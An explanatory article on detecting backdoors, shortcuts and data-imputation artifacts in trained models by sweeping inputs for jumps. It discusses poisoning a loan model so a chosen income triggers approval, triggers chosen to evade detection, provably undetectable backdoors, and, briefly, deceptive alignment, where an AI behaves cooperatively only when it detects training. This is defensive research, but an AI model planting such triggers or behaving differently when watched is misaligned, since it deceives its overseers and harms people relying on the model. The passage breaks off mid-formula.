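# Finding hidden triggers and shortcuts by searching for jumps in a model's outputs

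## What is a jump in a model's behaviour, and what might it reveal?

A jump is a place where a small change in one input changes a trained machine-learning model's output far more than expected. Inspectors search for jumps to find behaviour that the model's owner never intended. They pick an input with a plain meaning, such as a person's age or income, and give the model a long series of cases that differ only in that input. A jump may come from a rule that somebody secretly planted in the model, a rule of thumb that happened to work on the training data, or the way a clerk dealt with blank entries on a form, but it may also be correct behaviour.

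### Sweeps, steps and spikes

Here, a model is a function $f$ that maps inputs, such as the twenty entries on a loan application, to an output, such as a probability of approval between 0 and 1. The input under study is $x$, and all the other inputs together form the background, $b$. A sweep is a series of queries $f(x_1, b), f(x_2, b), f(x_3, b)$ and so on, in which $x$ moves through its range while $b$ stays fixed. An interpretable input dimension is an input that has a plain meaning and can vary alone in this way, such as income. The brightness of a single pixel in a photograph is a poor candidate because nobody has any expectation about how it should affect the output.

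Statisticians already draw such curves under other names. *midr* (2025), which presents a method for interpreting opaque models, defines the "ceteris paribus" curve (Latin for "other things being equal") this way, taking the background from one actual case in the data. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed plotting many of these curves together, one for each case.

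They had good reason to want many curves, because an average can hide an input's effect. In one simulation, they generated 1,000 cases in which the outcome changed with one input at a slope of −5 when another input was negative and +5 otherwise. They fitted a model and averaged its curves over all the backgrounds. The average was nearly flat, as though the input had no effect, while the individual curves clearly rose or fell. Averaging can hide a jump in the same way, since a jump of 0.5 in one background out of fifty moves the average by only 0.01. A single sweep describes the model's behaviour around one background, and it describes less of the whole as the number of inputs grows. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) notes that the curve can give the complete picture with one input, is a good local approximation with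 two, and is far less informative with many.

A jump can be a step or a spike. In a step, the output moves to a new level and stays there. In a spike, the output leaves the curve at one value, or in a narrow band of values, and then returns.

A steep slope can look like a jump on a coarse grid, but querying the model at smaller intervals can tell them apart. Suppose that approval rises from 0.3 to 0.7 between incomes of 4,000 and 4,100. The inspector can query the model again at 4,010, 4,020 and so on. A steady slope would spread the rise evenly, with about 0.04 in each of the ten smaller intervals, whereas a jump would put the whole 0.4 in one interval, however finely the inspector divides the range. Some inputs, such as the year named in a prompt, come only in whole units. Once the inspector has tested every unit, they can only compare the change with the changes around it.

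Many jumps have legitimate causes. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses data from the economists Carpenter and Dobkin to show that US death rates jump at age 21, the minimum legal drinking age, mainly because of motor vehicle accidents. The daily number of car accidents in New York City changed abruptly in early 2020, when the pandemic arrived, and *FAST* (2024) uses this example to argue for models that can represent breaks. A model of either quantity would be better if it included the jump.

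### Backdoors, shortcuts and coding artifacts

A backdoor is usually defined as behaviour that an attacker plants in a model so that it produces an output the attacker selected when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and otherwise behaves normally (*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, 2026). In an example from *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), an attacker adds a red square to a small fraction of the training images, typically around 1 percent in such attacks, and labels those images "dog". The trained model still recognises a horse, but it answers "dog" when the trigger, the red square, is added to the photograph. The attacker also wants accuracy on ordinary inputs to stay about the same, so a routine accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor to the model's owner.

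A model can learn a shortcut without anyone planting it. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data but fails where the intended rule would hold, and the input it relies on is called a spurious feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a model that sorts photographs of birds into land birds and water birds. Water birds usually appear in front of water, so the model can do well by looking at the background, but this rule fails on a land bird at the seaside. A photographer's signature that appears only on the water-bird pictures would also be a spurious feature, though it would lead to a shortcut only if the model used it. What counts as spurious depends on the task. If the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the water would be the right thing to look at.

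A data-coding artifact is a pattern that comes from how people recorded, filled in or encoded the data rather than from what they measured. Blank entries are a common source, because many learning methods cannot handle them and people have to fill them in. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, list the usual choices: the mean, the median, an estimate from another model, or a special value such as 0, −99 or +99. If a clinic enters 99 whenever staff did not ask a patient's age, a model trained on its records will learn a pattern for age 99 that has little to do with being that old.

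### One spike, three explanations

Here is an invented case. A lender has a model that estimates the probability that its staff would approve an application, trained on their past decisions. An inspector sweeps monthly income from 0 to 10,000 in steps of 100, which takes 101 queries, and keeps every other entry on the form fixed. The probability climbs smoothly from 0.20 to 0.80. For simplicity, let it climb in a straight line, by 0.006 per query. Around the middle of the range the results are these:

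| Monthly income | Approval probability |
|---|---|
| 4,200 | 0.452 |
| 4,300 | 0.458 |
| 4,400 | 0.990 |
| 4,500 | 0.470 |
| 4,600 | 0.476 |

The line predicts 0.464 at 4,400. The curve changes by 0.532 between 4,300 and 4,400, almost ninety times the usual change, and is back on the line at 4,500. This is plainly a spike, but its cause is much less certain.

Somebody may have planted the jump. A person with access to the training data could have added a batch of weak applications, all with an income of 4,400 and all marked "approved", so that accomplices need only write that number on the form. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) use a similar fraud as their motivating example in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, in which an adversary secures a loan by slightly altering one or a few entries. On the four benchmark datasets they attacked, one of them about loans, changing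 a single entry gave a success rate close to 100 percent. However, their single-entry triggers lay outside the normal range. When they used ordinary values, they combined three entries to make sure that no clean record matched by accident. A trigger on one ordinary income would be cruder, since it would also fire for every honest applicant who earns 4,400.

Or the model may have learned a shortcut. Suppose a large local employer paid all its junior staff exactly 4,400 a month and guaranteed their loans, so the lender approved nearly all of them. If the application form has no field for the employer, an income of exactly 4,400 is the best available sign of the guarantee. This rule works on past applications, but it fails for someone who earns the same amount elsewhere, and for everyone once the employer raises its wages.

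The remaining explanation involves blank forms rather than fraud or an employer. Suppose the lender has 100,000 past applications, and 20,000 of them have no income filled in, mostly because the applicants were long-standing customers whom the staff did not bother to ask. The staff approved 19,860 of these. Somebody preparing the data then filled each blank with the average stated income, 4,400. Only 100 applicants really earned that amount, and the staff approved 46 of them. If we ignore the other entries on the form, the model is now trained on 20,100 applications at 4,400, of which the staff approved 19,906, or 99 percent.

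Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2021), in *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress*, proved the general version of this arithmetic. Given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible learning method, the prediction at the filled-in value is

$$\alpha \cdot (\text{average outcome where the entry was missing}) + (1-\alpha) \cdot (\text{average outcome where the value is real}),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of records at that value whose entry was originally missing. In the example $\alpha$ is 20,000/20,100, or 0.995, so the long-standing customers decide the result almost alone. At every other income they have no influence whatever, and so the curve returns to normal at 4,500. Josse and colleagues (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, had earlier worked out the case of a continuous input, where practically nobody has exactly the filled-in value and the prediction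 there is simply the average outcome of those whose entry was missing. The same mechanism produced a spike that Chen and colleagues found in a hospital model's curve for blood oxygen.

For an applicant with a blank income line, 0.99 is the most accurate prediction available, but it is wrong for the rare applicant who really earns 4,400. Filling in blanks more carefully, for example with the value expected from the person's other entries, does not reliably remove the problem. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) proves that the best possible predictor on data filled in this way must have discontinuities, unless the ideal predictor for complete data is already optimal on the filled-in data.

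### Finding a jump and explaining it

All three explanations lead to the same 101 numbers. They differ in how the training data came about, so no analysis of the numbers can distinguish them. Explaining a jump therefore requires different evidence from finding one.

The categories also overlap. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats a trigger as a spurious feature that an attacker has added on purpose, which leaves intent as the main difference between a backdoor and a shortcut. Khaddaj and colleagues go further and argue that without assumptions about the structure of the data, triggers are indistinguishable from natural features. They pasted realistic hats onto training pictures of cats, kept the correct labels, and obtained a model that leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. They also point out that a natural feature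 can act like a backdoor trigger even when nobody has tampered with the data, as when adding a tennis ball to a picture makes an ordinary image classifier answer "tennis ball".

They conclude that every defence against backdoors rests on some assumption, stated or not. The search for jumps assumes that a legitimate response to an input like income changes gradually, so an abrupt change deserves an explanation. This seems reasonable for income but needs care for age, as the deaths at 21 show.

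Explaining the spike at 4,400 requires checking the original records. If filled-in blanks caused it, 4,400 should equal the average of the stated incomes, and many applications with that value should have no income on the original form. A planted trigger should leave a smaller group of approvals that the rest of the form does not justify, and payroll records would reveal the employer. But a planted trigger could also use the average. Pleiter and colleagues tried the mean, the median and the most common value of an entry as triggers, because such values attract little attention. The mean worked worst of the values they tried, but finding that 4,400 is the average income would still not rule out a planted trigger.

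Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, used treatment records as a separate check on a sudden change in risk. In their model of deaths in intensive care, the risk is highest at moderately raised levels of creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys, and drops sharply for patients with the worst levels. Those patients were probably doing better because doctors treated them more aggressively. The records show that the use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis, rises sharply at 3 and again at 6 milligrams per decilitre. The curve alone would not have suggested dialysis, and could be misread as evidence that severe kidney trouble is protective. The link with treatment is an association, and the researchers say that firm causal claims would need prospective studies.

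### What the search needs, and how it goes wrong

To search for jumps, an inspector only needs to submit inputs and read outputs. They can run a sweep on any model without seeing its code, internal numbers or training data, but each sweep covers only one background.

Some models allow a more direct route. In an additive model the prediction is a sum of separate contributions,

$$g(\text{prediction}) = c + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j),$$

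where $c$ is a constant, the sum runs over all the inputs $x_j$, $g$ is a fixed conversion (for probabilities, usually to log-odds) and each $f_j$ is a shape function, the curve that gives one input's contribution. The inspector can simply plot $f_j$ and look. Changing the background moves the whole curve up or down on the converted scale and leaves its shape alone, so one curve per input covers every background. It matters which kind of curve the model uses. *FAST* describes additive models whose shape functions are flat between a list of breakpoints, so that anyone can read the breaks off the list, whereas a smoothing spline drawn through the New York accident data glides over the break of 2020 and hides it. Flat pieces have the opposite drawback: every breakpoint is formally a small step, and somebody still has to decide which ones are too large to ignore.

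Any rule for deciding this will sometimes raise a false alarm, and the false positive rate measures how often. For a method that classifies whole models, it is the share of clean models, those known to contain no planted backdoor, that the method flags. For example, 3 alarms on 100 clean models make a rate of 3 percent. For a method that marks places in a sweep, it is the share of harmless places it marks. Even a low rate can produce many alarms to check. At 5 percent, a sweep of 101 harmless points yields about five alarms, and sweeps over all twenty entries of a loan form yield about a hundred.

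Sparse data can cause false alarms. Lengerich and colleagues warn that some apparent breaks in their curves may reflect regions with few patients, and they refit the model on many random resamples of the data to see where the curve is uncertain. Whether an alarm is false also depends on what the inspector is looking for. Someone looking for a backdoor would count a spike caused by filled-in incomes as a false positive, but the person responsible for the lender's data would need to fix it.

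## Which triggers and shortcuts cause a jump, and how many queries does it take to find one?

The sweep in the loan example found the spike at 4,400 partly by luck, because it moved in steps of 100 and 4,400 is a multiple of 100. If the spike had been at 4,437, the same 101 queries would have produced a straight line. The number of queries an inspector needs depends mostly on the shape of the hidden rule and how many inputs it involves. It also depends on the kind of model, because some models can change abruptly at a point while others can only climb steeply.

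### Slopes in networks, steps in trees, words in text

A neural network with continuous numerical inputs has no true discontinuities. It passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer multiplies the numbers by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple fixed function, the activation. The common activation ReLU, for example, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each of these operations has a limited slope, so the whole network has one too. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz continuous, which means that there is a constant $K$ with

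$$|f(u) - f(v)| \le K\,|u - v| \quad \text{for all inputs } u \text{ and } v.$$

As $v$ approaches $u$, the right-hand side shrinks to zero and the difference in output has to shrink with it. A review of the subject, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, gives the standard upper limit for a network of $L$ layers:

$$K \le \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert W_\ell \rVert_2 \cdot \mathrm{Lip}(\rho_\ell).$$

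Here $\lVert W_\ell \rVert_2$ is the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and $\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_\ell)$ is the steepest slope of the layer's activation function. That slope is 1 for ReLU and 1/4 for the sigmoid, which turns a score into a probability. Some earlier papers gave the sigmoid's steepest slope as 1.

This limit is often too loose to help an inspector. Suppose the lender's network takes income divided by 10,000 as input, so one extra unit of income changes the input by 0.0001. The network has four layers, each with a spectral norm of 10, and a sigmoid at the end. Then $K$ is at most $10^4/4 = 2{,}500$, and one extra unit of income can move the approval probability by at most 0.25. With a fifth such layer, the limit becomes 2.5, which rules out nothing because a probability cannot change by more than 1. *Improved Scalable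 Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the product of spectral norms arguably the most popular bound for large networks in practice, but says it can be overly conservative.

A sweep gives a lower bound on $K$, because $K$ must be at least as large as the steepest slope between two neighbouring queries. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) similarly uses finite samples for a lower bound. But finite samples can't show how steep the function gets between the points queried.

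For whole-number inputs, the difference between a steep slope and a discontinuity doesn't matter in practice. The expression $r(x-4399) - 2r(x-4400) + r(x-4401)$, where $r$ is ReLU, is continuous, but it equals 1 at 4,400 and 0 at every other whole number. If a network adds half of this expression to its output, the only effect on whole-number queries is a spike of 0.5 at 4,400.

Neural networks do not readily learn such narrow shapes in ordinary training, at least on tabular data. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) reports that smoothing away the fine detail in the training answers markedly reduced the accuracy of models built from decision trees but barely affected neural networks. This suggests that the networks had not been learning that detail. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes the same weakness and reports that networks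 did better on tabular data when each input had its own learned activation function. A network poisoned at an income of 4,400 might therefore also respond somewhat at 4,390 and 4,410, which would make the spike wider and easier to find. Neither paper tested this on backdoors.

A decision tree's output, by contrast, changes only in steps. The tree tests conditions such as whether income is below 4,370.5, and it gives the same output for everyone who reaches the same leaf, the end of a path of tests. Practical models often add up hundreds of trees, so a sweep shows many small steps. Opening the model file helps because it shows where the thresholds are. If the trees compare income with 300 different thresholds, one query in each of the 301 resulting intervals covers all 10,001 whole-number incomes for a given background.

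Text has no natural measure of a small change. A language model converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers and does continuous arithmetic on these lists, but someone typing a prompt cannot submit anything halfway between two words. Even in the continuous arithmetic, the slope has no overall limit. Luo and colleagues explain that standard self-attention, the operation that combines information from different words, is only locally Lipschitz, with a bound that grows with the length of the text and the size of the numbers. The smallest possible edit can also change the meaning greatly, as when "not" is deleted from a sentence, and the output should then change greatly too.

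An inspector can give text inputs some order by fixing a sentence and varying only a number or a date in it. The order comes from the meaning of the number or date and has little to do with its spelling. A step of one year changes all four digits from 1999 to 2000 but only one from 2000 to 2001.

### From a step to a rule over three inputs

Suppose income takes whole values from 0 to 10,000 (10,001 possibilities) and the model always gives the same answer to the same form. The table shows how many queries it would take to find different hidden rules in a single background.

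| Hidden rule | What a sweep of income shows | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Step: more approvals from 4,371 upward | a new level that lasts | about 14, once the ends are known to differ |
| Band: approve from 4,400 to 4,499 | a raised stretch, then a return | about 115 |
| Single-value spike: approve at exactly 4,437 | one point off the curve | up to 10,001 |
| Three exact values together | nothing, unless the background already has the other two | up to about $10^{12}$ |
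| Smooth reliance on a spurious feature | no jump | no number is enough |

Finding a step takes few queries because each answer rules out half of the remaining range. Say the approval probability is about 0.3 for incomes below 4,371 and about 0.7 from there on. The inspector has queried 0 and 10,000 and got different answers. They try 5,000 and get 0.7, so the step is lower down. At 2,500 and 3,750 they get 0.3, so it is higher. At 4,375 they get 0.7, and four queries have reduced the range from 10,000 to 625. After 14 queries only two neighbouring incomes remain, since $2^{14}$ is 16,384. This procedure is called bisection, and it is the standard example in research on active learning, where a learner chooses which examples to ask about. *Activized Learning* (2011) gives $\log_2(m) + 1$ as the number of requests needed to find a threshold among $m$ points.

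Bisection will return two neighbouring incomes even if the model has no jump. If the output rises smoothly from 0.20 to 0.80, bisection narrows in on the point where the output passes 0.50, and the last two outputs differ by only 0.00006. The inspector therefore has to check the size of the final difference, and may need a statistical test to decide whether it is unusual.

A search needs more queries when answers vary at random, as they do when a language model samples its words. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) describes a search that repeats each question until the average answer is clear enough. As a rough example, suppose a model outputs "yes" 30 percent of the time below the step and 70 percent above it. By Hoeffding's inequality, 71 repetitions at each of the 14 stages are enough to keep the total risk of a wrong choice under 5 percent.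 That makes 994 queries, about a tenth of the number of items in the full list.

If a curve has several steps, its two ends may have the same output, and bisection needs two points with different outputs to start. *MaxiMin Active Learning in Overparameterized Model Classes* (2019) analyses a procedure for this case. The procedure queries the midpoint of the largest unexplored gap until two points give different outputs, bisects between them, and then returns to the largest gap. This works well when the steps are spread fairly evenly.

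A band is such a curve with two steps that cancel. *Statistical Active Learning Algorithms for Noise Tolerance and Differential Privacy* (2013) explains that the hard part is landing inside the band, after which two bisections find its edges. A sweep in steps of 100 is certain to hit a band of 100 incomes and takes 101 queries. Finding each edge takes seven more, for a total of 115. But the inspector has to guess the band's width in advance, and a band of ten incomes needs a grid ten times as fine.

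A single-value spike is the extreme case. Every query that misses it returns an ordinary answer and rules out only one income. No clever order of questions helps: the worst case is 10,001 queries, the average about half of that, and the original sweep of 101 points has a 1 percent chance of success. Theory on testing whole functions gives the same picture. *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (2012) presents a test of whether a function keeps within a given slope, with a query count proportional to

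$$\frac{n \log k}{\varepsilon},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs, $k$ the number of values each can take, and $\varepsilon$ the share of the function's values that somebody would have to change to make it comply. With a permitted slope of 0.0001 per unit of income, a step of 0.4 has to be spread over about 4,000 incomes. Then $\varepsilon$ is about 0.4 and the formula gives roughly 33, leaving aside its constant. To remove a spike, it is enough to change one value, so $\varepsilon$ is 1/10,001 and the formula gives about 133,000, far more than querying every income.

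One known example makes a band much easier to find. If a fraud investigator comes across an application that the model approved because of a band, the search can start inside that band and find both edges in at most 26 queries. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) makes the general point that a source of counterexamples can be exponentially more powerful than the ability to query chosen points, and illustrates this with intervals on a line.

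The endpoints of the sweep also matter. The single-entry triggers that Pleiter and colleagues planted lay outside the normal range of the data, so a sweep that stopped at the largest income on file would have missed them. Adding a few queries at absurdly high and low values is an easy precaution.

A rule may need several inputs at once. Suppose it fires only if the income, the loan amount and the monthly rent all have particular values, and each input has 10,001 possible values. There are $10{,}001^3$ combinations, or about $10^{12}$, and trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take more than thirty years. Sweeping one input at a time shows nothing unless the other two are already set to the values that the rule needs. Thirty years is a worst case that assumes the inspector has no idea where to look. Triggers made of common values are easier to find, because real applications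 will sometimes contain all but one of them.

A search for jumps misses smooth reliance on a spurious feature, however many queries it uses. Suppose the lender's staff used to write longer comments on applications that they intended to approve. The model learned this, and each extra word in the comment adds 0.002 to the approval probability. A 200-word comment therefore raises the probability by 0.40 compared with an empty one, which could easily decide the outcome, yet no single word makes a noticeable difference. Two queries, one with each of these comments, reveal the dependence, but somebody still has to judge whether comment length should affect the decision at all. Inputs with only two values, such as whether the applicant has a landline, require the same judgement, because they have no intermediate values and so the inspector has no neighbouring changes to compare.

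### Sweeping many backgrounds

All of these counts are for one background. Averaging over many backgrounds works poorly because it shrinks a jump that occurs in only a few of them. If approval jumps by 0.6 at an income of 4,371, but only for the 2 percent of applicants with a certain postcode, the average curve moves by 0.012, only twice the ordinary change between neighbouring points in the original sweep.

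With separate curves, the inspector has to meet the condition only once to see the full 0.6. If a share $p$ of applicants satisfies it, the chance that at least one of $n$ random backgrounds does is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.02$, this passes 95 percent at $n = 149$. The number needed is about $3/p$, so a condition that one applicant in a thousand meets requires about 3,000 backgrounds. A condition that no genuine applicant meets will never appear in backgrounds drawn from the lender's files, and an attacker has good reason to choose such a condition.

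Searching for a step across 149 backgrounds takes only 2,384 queries, with two at the ends and 14 in between for each background. Searching the same backgrounds for single-value spikes in any of twenty inputs, each with 10,001 values, takes nearly 30 million. A small tabular model that answers a thousand queries a second would need about eight hours. With a large language model that is billed per answer, a search of this size would cost too much.

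Goldstein and colleagues offer a visual test of whether the background matters. In an additive model the individual curves run parallel, so an inspector needs only one. But a few parallel curves are weak evidence about rare conditions. In the example, twenty random backgrounds have a 67 percent chance of not including the postcode.

*RHALE* (2023) points out that individual curves, like their average, are unreliable when inputs are correlated. For example, a sweep may put an income of 10,000 on the form of a student who has no job. The training data contains few such people, so it does little to constrain the model's answer. A jump there may never affect a real applicant, so an inspector looking for unintended shortcuts can reasonably give it less weight. The inspector can't discount it when looking for a backdoor, because an attacker can submit an implausible form.

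### The surface around a trigger can be unusually smooth

One might expect a backdoored model to be especially unstable around triggered inputs. If a trigger makes the classifier label a photograph of a dog "cat", the photograph still looks like a dog. It should therefore lie close to other photographs of dogs, and adding a little noise should restore the correct label.

Experiments by Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, found the reverse. They planted small patterns in the corner of training pictures from two standard collections, Fashion MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10 (colour photographs of objects and animals). To see how stable a trained classifier was around a test picture, they made 250 copies with random noise and computed

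$$W = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of copies that the classifier assigned to class $k$. This measure is 0 if all the copies get the same class, and 0.69 if they split evenly between two. Around pictures with a working trigger, noise rarely changed the answer, if it ever did. The surface was also smoother for triggers that worked better, with a correlation of −0.77 between $W$ and the trigger's success rate across 17 cases on CIFAR10.

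The jump still exists, but it lies between the picture without the trigger and the picture with it. Adding noise to the triggered picture tests only the triggered side of the jump, where the trigger overrides everything else. An inspector of the loan model could have the same problem. If the trigger is a particular postcode and a background contains it, the approval probability stays at 0.99 as the inspector varies income in that background. A program that looks only for jumps would pass this as normal, although it is very strange for approval not to depend on income.

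So it makes sense to record flat curves as well as jumps, and to compare curves across backgrounds. If an income of 4,400 always triggers approval, the 149 curves will be far apart at most incomes but all meet near 0.99 at 4,400. The noise also altered the trigger pattern, which kept working. A trigger that tolerates small deviations would appear in a sweep as a band of values, which is easier to find than a single value. All of this is extrapolation, since Grosse and colleagues worked only with images and pixel noise.

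Their own results also show that unusual flatness can't prove somebody planted a pattern, only that the pattern dominates the model's decision. They ran Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest pattern that sends every picture to the same class, on both clean and backdoored models. The patterns it constructed had never been in the training data, but the test based on $W$ flagged all of them as triggers.

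### Backdoors that no feasible querying can find

For some backdoors, more queries will not help. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company could then charge customers to learn which insignificant digits of their applications to change so that the classifier approves their loans. The paper proves that a dishonest trainer can add this kind of backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

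Such a backdoor does cause jumps. Every application has a close neighbour that gets the opposite decision, but the inspector has no practical way of finding it. If the trigger involved income alone, 10,001 queries would be enough to check for it. But a form with twenty such entries has about $10^{80}$ possible versions, so a search cannot feasibly find a trigger that depends on all of them together. A search for jumps can therefore show that a particular input causes no jump in particular backgrounds, but it cannot certify that a model from an untrusted source has no backdoor.

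Access to the model's internals does not always help. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain training methods and under further assumptions, an inspector with all the weights and the training data could not feasibly tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a related result for a class of deep networks. Their backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a very different one for which the network gives almost the same output, even though the output should change. This leaves no jump to search for. The result requires a specific design, including a random first layer that training leaves unchanged, so it does not cover deep networks in general.

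A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers, so that no tiny change to the input can change the result much. This smooths out all jumps, including useful ones. The defender needs to know roughly how much the trigger changes an input, because an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare a larger trigger, and adding more noise lowers accuracy.

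### Judging an input is easier than searching for one

The defender has a better chance if it only has to judge an input that has already arrived. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. An attacker chooses an ordinary function $f$ and a distribution of inputs. The trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from this distribution, and the attacker builds a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives a different answer from $f$ at $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the ordinary function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

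If the trigger were not chosen at random, the attacker could make the ordinary and backdoored functions interchangeable, and the defender could do no better than guess.

Their defender collects the model's answers on a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer for the input being checked. It repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and flags the input if the vote differs from the model's answer. Each sample contains only about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, so it has at least a four-in-five chance of including none that the attacker altered. For a spike at one of 10,001 incomes, each sample would contain about 2,000 incomes.

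With unlimited computing time, the best confidence any defender can achieve is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC} \cdot \varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". VC stands for the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is: the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. It is 1 for rules of the form "approve above this income" and 2 for rules that approve within an interval. Defence becomes reliable when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}$. The fewer inputs the attacker changes, the more out of place the trigger looks beside the rest of the function. This reverses the query counts above: a single-value spike is the hardest rule to search for and the easiest to recognise once the input is at hand.

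In a simplified example, an application arrives with an income of 4,400, and the model returns 0.99. The inspector queries the same form with incomes of 4,399 and 4,401 and gets 0.46 both times. If the rule needs three exact values, changing any one of them switches it off, so testing two neighbouring values for each of the twenty entries is enough to find it. This takes 40 queries, whereas a search from scratch might take $10^{12}$. The method would fail if the rule accepted a wide band of values, because the neighbours would trigger it too. Legitimate thresholds would still cause false alarms.

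Computing time limits the general method. Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender can efficiently protect any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently. They also proved that no efficient defence exists for circuits in general, under cryptographic assumptions that include being able to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can work out how it operates. Decision trees are an exception. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the questions on the path that the suspect input takes through the tree. A rule that affects very few inputs needs a long path, and ordinary inputs rarely follow one. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most about a 0.1 percent chance of reaching a leaf twenty or more questions deep. This check needs no queries beyond the suspect input itself.

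Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an advanced AI system behaves cooperatively only when it finds signs of being in training. They note that the analogy is flawed because nobody would pick the trigger at random in deceptive alignment, so the guarantee does not carry over.

A defender with many triggered inputs may be able to recover the whole rule. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues this for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training data. The attacker's training run learns the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and learn it too. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned labels to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. The argument does not cover the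 undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their trainer alters the model or its random numbers directly.

Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of sixteen numbers as triggers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models reached 86 to 94 percent accuracy on new lists with 10,000 triggered examples, and the defender's models reached 85 to 93 percent. When the rule depended on all sixteen positions through a random secret key, both sets of models stayed near 50 percent, which is chance.

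Getting the examples remains difficult. In another experiment, the rule required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. Kaneko proposed inputs using Piccolo, a program that uses a model's internals to guess likely trigger words, and labelled each input by whether it triggered the backdoor. For one or two strings, this worked as well as knowing the true rule. For three to eight strings, the defender needed somewhat more examples, and for ten strings, most runs failed to recover the rule within 10,000 examples.

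## How is a jump located and tested?

Drawing a curve for each of twenty inputs in 149 backgrounds produces 2,980 curves, too many to judge by eye, so an inspector needs a procedure that locates possible jumps and measures their size. Most such procedures come from time series analysis, where a change point is a moment at which the data start to behave differently. They work on any ordered series of numbers, including the outputs of a sweep. But statisticians designed them for noisy measurements, and the common ones assume that the series is level between changes. A model whose output rises gradually with income can therefore lead them to report a jump where there is none.

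### Scanning for a change in mean

Suppose a sweep of ten queries returns these outputs:

0.20, 0.22, 0.21, 0.19, 0.20, 0.70, 0.71, 0.69, 0.72, 0.70

The cumulative-sum scan, or CUSUM, tries every place where the series could split in two and compares the mean before the split with the mean after it. For a split after output number $\tau$ out of $n$, it computes

$$C_\tau = \sqrt{\frac{\tau(n-\tau)}{n}}\;\bigl|\bar y_{1:\tau}-\bar y_{\tau+1:n}\bigr|.$$

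The square root reduces the weight of splits near the ends, where one of the two means is calculated from very few outputs. For a split after the fifth output, the means are 0.204 and 0.704, the square root is 1.58, and the statistic is about 0.79. Splitting after the fourth or sixth output gives only 0.64 or 0.65, so the scan places the change after the fifth.

Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022) justify this comparison in *Detecting A Single Change-point*. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $C_\tau^2/\sigma^2$ is the likelihood-ratio statistic for a change at $\tau$, which measures how much better two means fit the data than one.

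The scan picks the largest of many values, so it needs a higher threshold than a test at one place chosen in advance. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) describes a common version of the test, which scales the statistic differently:

$$R=\max_k \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt n}\left|\sum_{t\le k}y_t-\frac{k}{n}\sum_{t\le n}y_t\right|.$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the whole series. In a long series of noise around a constant level, $R$ behaves like the largest distance from zero of a Brownian bridge, a random path that starts and ends at zero. That distance exceeds 1.36 only 5 percent of the time, so an $R$ above 1.36 counts as evidence of a change.

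### Several jumps in one curve

Binary segmentation repeats the scan. It finds the best split, keeps it if the improvement is large enough, and then searches each of the two parts in the same way until no split passes. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, write the condition for keeping a split as

$$\text{cost}(y_{1:\tau})+\text{cost}(y_{\tau+1:n})+\beta<\text{cost}(y_{1:n}),$$

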